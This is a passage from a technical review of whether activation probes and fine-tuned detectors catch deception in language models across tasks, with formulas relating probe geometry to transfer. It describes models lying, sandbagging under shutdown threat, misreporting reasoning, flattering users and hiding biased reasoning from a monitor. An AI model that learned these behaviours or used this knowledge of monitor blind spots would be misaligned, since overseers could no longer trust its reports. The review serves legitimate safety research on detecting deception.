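Prompts that elicit lies often share a template as well as an instruction. In *Rift*, transfer between subjects was perfect, but every lie prompt set up a fiction game and every honest prompt was a short, direct question. A probe that recognised only the template would have scored just as well.

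In a later experiment, *Rift* changes the template between training and testing. It trains probes on role-play lies and tests them on a bluffing game, where the model has to make the user believe something false. It also does the reverse. The mean AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 when the family changed too. The role-play wording therefore can't account for all of the transfer. But both formats include an instruction to mislead, so the probes could still have relied on that.

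Prompt length was another possible shortcut, because the lie prompts were longer. *Rift* tested this by adding neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen2.5 and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so the drop may mean either that the original probe relied on length or that the filler introduced a new difference.

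### Trigger words and phrasing

Probes trained to detect harmful requests can rely on the wording of a request rather than its harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on the same task, but they detected only 0% to 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

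To find out what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. Other types of classifier did no better. On one model, logistic regression and a small neural network classified about 23% to 30% correctly. The original probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

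GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes depend on the phrasing typical of malicious prompts. But the probes had classified most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, so they may classify any unfamiliar prompt that way. Rephrasing the harmful prompts as well would have tested this. All these figures depend on a fixed threshold, so some of the changes may come from a shift in scores rather than from the probes becoming worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

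When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. Their inference is plausible but not certain, because a model may judge whether a request is harmful only when asked to, so the activations for the request alone might not contain that judgement.

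### Checking for shortcuts with a text-only classifier

The easiest way to check for a shortcut is to train a classifier on the text alone, without activations. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple method, on counts of words and short phrases. Its same-task accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95, so surface wording was almost enough to solve the source task. A high text-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it. Some of the wording may also be legitimate evidence, since a request for bomb-making instructions will usually mention a bomb.

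A low text-only score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Kumar's text-only classifier, which weights words by how distinctive they are, had an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.48 for the largest. The probe scored close to 1.00 at every size, so the gap between the two widened only because the text-only score fell, though Kumar takes the widening as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less tied to surface text.

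This text classifier was presumably given the answers without the system prompts, whose wording would have revealed every label. The probe used activations from the end of the answer, which also depend on the system prompt, so it had a cue that the classifier lacked. A fair text-only check should include all the text in the model's context. Even then, a classifier based on word counts can miss cues in word order or layout.

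### Checking what a probe can memorise with control labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

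| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the network can memorise random tags almost as easily as it learns the real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech in an accessible way.

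High selectivity doesn't establish that the activations encode the target property when the dataset contains a shortcut, though a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats it as a sign that they do. Randomising the labels breaks their link to the shortcut as well as to the property. In the two-feature example, a probe with weights (0, 4) ignores deception but would score 1.00 with the real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones.

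Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a language model through prompts, and reports 74.48% accuracy on a control task of predicting randomly assigned word tags. The paper questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone, because the model's representations may already contain the information needed.

Control labels are more useful when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions.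 A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

For deception, a researcher could shuffle labels among transcripts that share a template or system prompt. This would not change any labels in Kumar's factual questions, because all transcripts with the same system prompt have the same label. A probe could therefore fit those labels equally well by detecting the instruction or the lie. Where such a control is possible, it tests only the chosen cue, and a probe that outperforms the control may still rely on another cue.

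### Checking with matched pairs

A matched pair contains one honest and one deceptive transcript that are as similar as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5-397B answers a multiple-choice question after receiving a hint. In both transcripts, the model mentions the hint in its private reasoning but not in its visible answer. In the honest transcript, the hint points to C, the correct answer, and the model chooses C. In the deceptive one, the hint points to D, and the model argues for D. Both transcripts end with the same follow-up question and the same reply, "Yes", which is true in the honest transcript and a lie in the deceptive one.

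One of their probes scored the deceptive transcript above all 197 honest transcripts from this model, and the honest one below all 197 deceptive transcripts. The presence of a hint, its concealment and the wording of the reply can't explain the difference in scores within this pair. But the two transcripts also differ in the letter chosen, whether the answer is correct, and whether the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given without it. A probe that detected wrong answers would also rank this pair correctly. Ruling that out would require more pairs, such as honest mistakes matched with deliberate ones.

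### Separating the cue from the property

The most direct check is to build examples in which the suspected cue and the property point in opposite directions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for its probes, whose training data never separate benchmark format from testing. The test data add casual prompts meant to represent tests, and ordinary requests that a language model has rewritten in benchmark format. The table shows how often the probe classified each kind of prompt as a test:

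| Format | Tests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe's answer depends almost entirely on the benchmark layout, not on how formal the language is. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without that layout, barely changed the answer.

Changing the cue can also change the property. A request rewritten as a multiple-choice question arguably looks like a test, so a probe that classifies it as one is not clearly wrong. The casual "tests", by contrast, are opening lines from a dialogue dataset and need not contain anything that suggests a test. The 0.0% for these prompts may therefore reflect the choice of examples as much as a fault in the probe.

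Rewriting can also introduce new cues. The rewriting model accidentally filled in answers in some of the requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these answers were present, and 94% to 95% after they were removed. If the answers had been left in, the results would have understated how much the probe relied on format.

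## Whether different tasks share one internal direction

A probe can fail on a new task because it learned a shortcut or because the model represents the two kinds of deception differently. Better training data from the source task can fix only the first problem.

Researchers have given three accounts of whether tasks share a direction in activation space. In the first, one direction separates honest from deceptive text in every task. *Rift* argues for a version of this, in which deception has largely the same linear geometry across model families, formats and languages. In the second, each task has its own direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for this in the case of correct and incorrect answers in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. In the third, Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum in which general directions, specific directions and directions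 shared by a few tasks coexist.

### How geometry determines transfer

Suppose the activations of honest and deceptive transcripts in the target task each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The two distributions have the same covariance S, which describes how much each activation entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together, but their means differ by a vector d. A probe with weights w gives a transcript with activation x the score w · x, again without the constant.

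Pick one deceptive and one honest transcript at random. The difference between their scores has mean w · d. Its variance is 2wᵀSw, because wᵀSw is the variance of the scores within each group and the two transcripts are independent. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ( w · d / √(2wᵀSw) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

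The best linear probe for the target task has weights w* = S⁻¹d. It separates the mean scores of the two groups by D = √(dᵀS⁻¹d) standard deviations. To compare another probe with it, let c be the correlation between the two probes' scores among transcripts with the same label:

c = wᵀSw* / √(wᵀSw · w*ᵀSw*)

Since Sw* = d, the numerator equals w · d, and w*ᵀSw* equals D². Substituting both into the first formula gives

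AUROC = Φ(cD / √2)

Transfer therefore depends on how separable the target task is (D) and how closely the transferred probe agrees with the best one (c). For D = 3, the formula gives:

| c | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 0.20 |

The correlation c is also a cosine between the two weight vectors, with each direction weighted by how much the target data vary along it. The ordinary cosine ignores this variation and can be badly misleading. For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two activation entries are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes give nearly opposite scores. But c is 0.83, because the second entry varies too little to affect the scores much.

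The ordinary cosine is the same whichever task is the target, but c depends on the target's covariance and D on its separability. Transfer can therefore succeed from one task to another and fail in reverse.

The model can use the same direction for two tasks even when c is low. Take the earlier probe with weight 1 on deception and 3 on a format cue, and suppose the direction for deception is the same in both tasks. In the target task, both features vary equally and independently within each group, and only the deception feature differs between the groups. The best probe for the target task then ignores the cue, so c is 1/√10, or about 0.32. With D = 3, the earlier probe's AUROC on the target task is 0.75.

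### What the similarity of two probes can predict

Ying and colleagues tested how well such a similarity predicts transfer between ten datasets: their five types of true and false statement, the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and the older role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, uses the covariance of all the target data, with honest and deceptive examples together, so it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores over the whole target dataset. In contrast, c uses only the variation within each group.

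A linear fit on this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in cross-task AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of distribution, it accounted for at least 95%.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the fit is so close. For two groups of equal size, the Mahalanobis cosine is

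C = c · √(1 + D²/4) / √(1 + c²D²/4)

C and AUROC flatten out in nearly the same way as the probe improves, so AUROC is nearly a straight-line function of C. With D = 3, the values of c in the table give C values of 1, 0.49, 0 and −0.62, and in all four cases AUROC is within 0.01 of 0.5 + 0.48C. When the follow-up used the within-group covariance instead, AUROC became an S-shaped function of the similarity, and the straight-line fit fell from 98% to 83%.

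The relationship also held for probes of gender, sentiment and topic, with R² above 0.93 in every condition. This breadth makes the measure useful, but we learn little about deception from the close fit, because a probe whose scores agree with those of a good probe will do well on the same data, whatever the two probes detect.

The measure also cannot predict transfer to an unseen task, because computing it requires the target's best probe, which requires labelled target data. A developer who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that methods for finding a direction without labels might remove this requirement, but they leave that to future work.

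Their estimates of D, which range from 22 to more than 2,700, are probably far too high for new examples. They come from the data used to fit the probes, where each dataset had fewer examples than the activations have entries. At a D of 20, even a probe with a c of 0.1 would have an AUROC of 0.92. By the same formula, a held-out AUROC between 0.95 and 0.999 corresponds to a D between 2.3 and 4.4.

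### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well among three datasets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets. In the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probe directions had an ordinary cosine similarity below 0.5, which the team calls nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles).

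That is an overstatement, because this model's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore indicate considerable overlap. The ordinary cosine also correlated only moderately with transfer, at 0.59.

Leaving out whole tasks gives better evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of seven datasets and tested it on the one left out, and performance dropped substantially each time. They then used the left-out dataset's labels to find the best weighted sum of the six probes trained on the other datasets. Even this sum did worse than a probe trained on the left-out dataset, so part of what that probe used was missing from the other six.

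A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each as the probe specialised for it, and so did the sum of the seven specialised probes. A shared direction would explain both results, but so would separate directions that barely interfere with one another, because their sum would work on all seven tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to test on a task left out of training.

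*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, beat two simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on that dataset. But its average accuracy on eight other datasets was close to 50%, the chance level. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better, which would be surprising if every task had an entirely separate direction.

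These results apply only indirectly to deception. Azizian and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, and a model can be wrong without any internal sign that it is. Signs of uncertainty may also differ between trivia and arithmetic even if lies about both look the same inside the model.

### Evidence for a spectrum

Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer between two tasks, because training on one task may not find it. A probe they trained on all their domains at once performed well on every one, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies that the other probes missed.

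This general direction cannot be measuring truth alone, because true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data and as honest in most of the other data. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be a sum of specific directions.

To find directions of different generality, they trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on every domain, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these directions and others shared by only some domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the rest.

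In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still classified their own type perfectly, but transferred to only some of the other remaining types. This suggests that some directions are shared by several types of truth but not all.

The experiments show that some directions work on only one dataset, but not that each represents a distinct kind of truth. Gemini-3-Pro generated most of the statements, and its false definitions may contain different writing patterns from its false facts about fiction. A direction that detected such a pattern would also work on only one domain. The spectrum account is also hard to refute, because it fits any mixture of good and bad transfer and doesn't predict which new task a probe will handle.

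The geometry can also change during training. Ying and colleagues compared Llama chat models with their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Qwen models showed the same change only when the probes were regularised much more strongly, so the size of the change depends partly on how the probe is trained.

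To see whether the directions affect behaviour, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed factual questions. They measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct answer than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most domain-specific directions raised this ratio, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

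These effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test was also a poor match for the general direction, because the questions involved only facts and that direction reflects sycophancy as well as factual truth. A monitor doesn't need a direction that controls the model's answers, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model relies on one general truth signal when it answers.

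### Lies with and without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous prompts gave it only an incentive to deceive. For each setting, Luikham computed a direction as the average difference between deceptive and honest activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabricated answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

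Probes transferred well between the settings, though not equally:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |

The 0.918 comes from the best combination of token positions for this transfer, so it may be slightly too high. Probes that classified the type of deception did much worse. When trained on instructed deception, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although they got almost all honest answers right.

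Luikham also found that directions from one setting changed behaviour in the other. Without intervention, the spontaneous omission prompts had an average deception score of 49.7 out of 100, as rated by a language model. Adding the direction from instructed omission raised this to 75.5, and subtracting it lowered the score to 17.4.

This is causal evidence of a link between the settings, but the directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. At that token, the two settings' directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.05 in the layer used for the probes, and a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. So a direction that controls deception well can still detect it poorly.

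The study is stronger evidence for a shared component than Kumar's transfer matrices, but it covers only one model and an easier change of task. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both settings, and both used the same basic layout.

### Different directions at different layers

Whether two tasks share a direction can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.

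An early-layer probe could produce this reversal by detecting whether the city and country belong together. A match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 38% and 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation had the larger share.

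Bürger and colleagues (2024) had earlier described truth as occupying a two-dimensional subspace, based on layer 12 alone. Poulis and colleagues interpret that result as a transitional stage in the model's processing. Probes for arithmetic and for counting items in longer lists became accurate only in later layers, so no single layer was best for every task. Poulis and colleagues labelled whether statements given to the model were true, so their results show how a shared direction can form but not whether one exists for lies.

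### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

If a general direction exists but ordinary training mixes it with shortcuts, removing the right parts of the activations should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with their role-play probe. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100 components of the role-play activations.

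They then built a small set of components for each target task. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component in turn, trained a probe on the role-play data using the enlarged set, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The final sets averaged 15 components for insider trading reports, 8 for the follow-up questions about insider trading, and 14 for sandbagging. They computed the final score on a separate part of the target data.

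In a version without target labels, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given, 6 out of 10, in two separate runs. These are the AUROCs on the two harder tasks:

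| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all activation entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components with target labels nearly closed the gap to a probe trained on the target task. When GPT-5-mini chose the components, the gap between the first and third rows shrank by 78% for insider trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. The follow-up questions were less informative because the original probe already did well on them.

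Taking the same number of components with the greatest variance gave much lower scores on both harder tasks, so the number of components alone doesn't explain the gain. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full probe, which fits the idea that the role-play probe relied on shortcuts.

Choosing the components that best separated the target examples also failed on sandbagging, where the probe scored below chance. A component can separate the examples in both tasks but in opposite directions, in which case the weights learned from role play have the wrong sign for the target task.

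The search with target labels is weaker evidence for a general direction than its scores suggest. Role play determined the weights, but the target labels determined which of 100 components received any weight, so the final direction came partly from the target task. The search chose no component for all three tasks and only five for two of them. This might mean that different tasks need different directions, or that several components carry similar information and the search picked among them almost arbitrarily.

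GPT-5-mini's choice is the better test because it used no target data. GPT-5-mini gave a high rating to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details, which could plausibly matter in many kinds of deception. It gave only 3 out of 10 to a component that contrasted talk of illness and leave with talk of project status, although the search had selected that component for two tasks. Yoo and Skapars did not check these interpretations by removing components from the running model, and they tested only one model and one source task.

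### Kumar's rejection of a single direction

Kumar concludes that the Gemma 3 results decisively reject the hypothesis of a single direction for deception. One argument compares probes that use different numbers of principal components on the factual questions:

| Components used | AUROC, range over four model sizes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.82–0.96 |
| 5 | 0.91–0.99 |
| 50 | 0.99–1.00 |

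This shows that the direction of greatest variance detects deception poorly, not that a single direction is insufficient. The first principal component follows whatever varies most in the activations, which might be the topic or the length of the answer. For example, if topic and deception vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the first component points along topic and scores at chance, even though the direction for deception could separate the labels perfectly.

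A linear probe on 50 components uses only one direction, because its 50 weights combine into a single weight vector in the original space. Kumar's full linear probe also uses one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 at every size. A small neural network, which isn't limited to one direction, did no better, so one direction is enough within this dataset.

Kumar also tested whether the differences between deceptive and honest activations lie mainly along a small set of directions, called a subspace. The test compares the variance along each principal component with the variance after randomly reversing the signs of the differences. No component exceeded this baseline in any dataset at the two sizes tested separately, not even one that held 90% of the variance.

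The test appears unable to detect such a subspace, because reversing the sign of a difference vector doesn't change its contribution to the variance around zero. The test is even less suitable if the analysis first subtracts the average difference, as principal component analysis normally does. This removes any shift common to all the real pairs. In the baseline, random signs bring the average close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the shift in place. A stronger common direction therefore makes it harder for the real data to exceed the baseline.

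The failed transfer between datasets is much better evidence. Kumar had predicted that if there were a single direction, a probe trained on any one dataset would score at least 0.90 on all the others. None of the four model sizes met that standard. This rules out a direction so dominant that ordinary training finds it from any one dataset. It doesn't justify Kumar's conclusion that no universal probe is possible, because a shared direction could exist even if each probe relied on a shortcut in its own data. Training on two datasets and testing on the third would be a fairer test of that possibility.

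## Labels that mean different things in different tasks

A probe could fail on a new task even if the model represented every lie in the same way, because the researchers who labelled that task may define "deceptive" differently. If the examples labelled deceptive show a different kind of behaviour from those in the probe's training data, or if some of the labels are wrong, a low score doesn't show that the probe is at fault.

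### Five behaviours with one label

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected many of the behaviours that researchers label as deception. The table gives examples from their data, and its last column shows when each would be a lie in the narrow sense of a statement the model believes to be false.

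| Behaviour | Example | When it is a lie in the narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | The system prompt tells the model to lie in a debate, and it does | If it believes that what it says is false |
| Playing a role | As a drug company's spokesperson, the model blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination | If it is making a claim to the user and not writing fiction |
| Flattering the user | The model drops its answer to agree with the user | If it still believes its first answer |
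| Misreporting its reasoning | The model picks a wrong answer marked with a star, then justifies it without mentioning the star | If it knows that the star decided the answer |
| Underperforming | Threatened with shutdown for playing chess too well, the model picks the weaker move | If it knows the better move and presents the weaker one as its best |

The labelling rules also differ. Hopkins and colleagues' written rules count omissions and technically true but misleading statements as lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues count neither. A probe that had learned either set of rules perfectly would therefore still make errors on data labelled under the other.

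### Why labels depend on beliefs and intentions

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Whether a transcript qualifies depends on what the model believes and what it wants. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, but we are unsure of both what a language model believes and what it wants. A chat model's only actions are further statements, so when two of them conflict, it is unclear which reflects its belief.

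Some misleading behaviour is reflexive. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts.

Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a model was trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. This would be strategic deception if the model was planning to conceal information, but not if it had just developed a habit of harsher wording.

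Role play creates a second ambiguity, because a false statement may be part of a fiction rather than a lie. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. Being asked may have prompted that suspicion, so these guesses don't show that the model regarded the scene as fiction when it gave the assurance. The insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used has the same problem, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.

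A prompt might also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to give up the claim. When the prompt said "pretend you are Qwen", Gemini gave up the claim once it was told to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. The evidence for this is weak, because obedience to the system prompt could explain both results. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't contradict a statement that it is Qwen.

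### A narrower target and three criteria for belief

One response is to label a transcript as deceptive only when the model states in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that such labels are sound for current models, but this method would label a transcript honest whenever the model deceives without saying so. A probe tested on these labels might detect only explicit statements about deceiving.

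Another reply is to leave intentions out and detect known falsehoods. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, though it still requires knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues adopt this target. They count a transcript as positive if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model, given everything before the reply, believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

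1. **Evidence in the context.** The earlier text clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool the model has used.
2. **Neutral questioning.** The model reliably gives one answer without pressure and contradicts it when the prompt adds pressure, with as little else changed as possible. In one test, the team kept a question only if the model chose the same answer in 10 out of 10 neutral runs.
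3. **Training.** The model performs well on training data that it could predict only by taking the fact on board. This covers both common knowledge and goals that researchers have trained into a model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the first criterion establishes the belief, because the transcript alone is then enough to label it. They call the others introspective, because labelling them requires further knowledge about the model.

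These criteria make labels easier to reproduce, but each relies on an assumption that Smith and colleagues question. The first criterion would establish that Gemini knew the facts about the breach, because the MASK prompt includes them, but a line of fiction might not assert anything. Neutral questioning works only if the model still holds the belief under pressure, and the training criterion works only if the model learned the fact and not just a set of responses.

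### Text the monitored model did not write

On-policy text comes from the monitored model, and off-policy text comes from any other source. Contextual labels usually transfer between models, because a reply that contradicts a tool's output is false whichever model reads it. Labels from neutral questioning apply only to the model that answered the questions. In the August 2026 replication, for example, the sandbagging labels described what a 70-billion-parameter model could do, while the probes used activations from much smaller models.

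With off-policy text, the monitored model also hasn't decided to lie. Most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an inserted "Yes" or "No". An honest answer followed by "No" and a false answer followed by "Yes" are both positive examples. Such transcripts train a probe to recognise that a reply is false given the conversation. Only a test on the model's own lies can show whether the probe recognises those too.

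A lie-detection probe could score well by detecting the model's own writing if most of the lies in the dataset were written by the model (on-policy) and most of the honest answers were not (off-policy). Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore added off-policy examples to the parts of their training data that contained on-policy ones.

Editing a transcript can also make it off-policy. One benchmark for sabotage by AI agents reminds the agent at every turn to pursue its hidden task, then leaves the reminders out of the saved transcript. A probe run on that transcript would read activations computed without the reminders, even though they had shaped the agent's actions. To avoid this, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the benchmark without the reminders.

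### Detectors trained on models' own lies

Detectors might generalise badly because off-policy lies teach them the wrong features. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues got open models to produce their own lies in 12 settings, collecting about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

To establish what the model believed, the researchers asked it each question neutrally, then again under pressure. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the set-up, and about 25% of the labels changed.

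The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training activation probes, to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each model on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of training data closed the gap.

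Asking a model whether a transcript contained a lie was a strong alternative. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the lie type and question wording, and its fine-tuned version scored only slightly higher on new lie types. Models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "Did you lie?". Some of these scores may be too high, because the debate transcripts include an explicit instruction to lie, which reveals the answer to any monitor that can see it.

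The result is relevant to probes because the detectors learned from the same kind of labels, and wrong labels or shortcuts in the data would cause errors in a probe too. The failure can't be due to the limits of a linear classifier, because a fine-tuned model can use all of its layers and change how they process the text.

The study doesn't show how well a probe would score on the same data, though. A more flexible detector may pick up shortcuts more easily, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that methods based on internal representations might do better. A probe also doesn't depend on whether the model can or will report the information it contains.

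### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues first suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. A star might determine which answer it picks, while a separate process writes the justification from the question alone. The model would then invent a plausible reason without knowing it was wrong. The better results for questions about "the AI" fit this account, but the team points out that they would also fit a model that avoids breaking character. Lack of access does not explain well why transfer from factual lies to role play failed, since the relevant facts in role play are usually in the prompt or common knowledge.

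Second, they suggest that some responses labelled as lies are reflexes. They cite the self-sycophancy data, which test whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself. GPT-5's review changed 46% of these labels. This is better evidence of noise than of reflexes, because the original rule counted any change of answer in the expected direction as a lie, and models sometimes change their answers at random. The main experiments used the reviewed labels, so the 46% doesn't measure the error rate in the detectors' training data.

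Random label errors lower a score in a predictable way. Suppose a fraction a of the labelled lies are really honest, a fraction b of the labelled honest answers are really lies, and mislabelled examples score like the class they truly belong to. A probe whose true AUROC is A will then have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Random label errors would lower a true score of 0.95 to 0.725, the middle of the range for new lie types, only if a and b added up to 0.5. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.75 on data that noisy, yet the fine-tuned models reached 0.95 on the types they were trained on. Random errors therefore explain little of the gap, unless the held-out types were labelled much less accurately. They also can't explain reversed scores like those in the transfer matrices, because the formula gives a value below 0.5 only if the probe is already below chance or the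 labels are wrong more often than right.

A detector can learn systematic labelling errors, unlike random ones. If a task labels every answer that agrees with the user as a lie, a detector of agreement will score perfectly on that task and fail on others.

The third explanation is that a role changes the model's beliefs, which would make some role-play labels wrong. The study doesn't test this directly. It checks whether models stick to their answers when asked "Are you sure?", but a model that believed its new answer would stick to it too. Smith and colleagues tell the model to drop the role and then ask again, which would be more informative.

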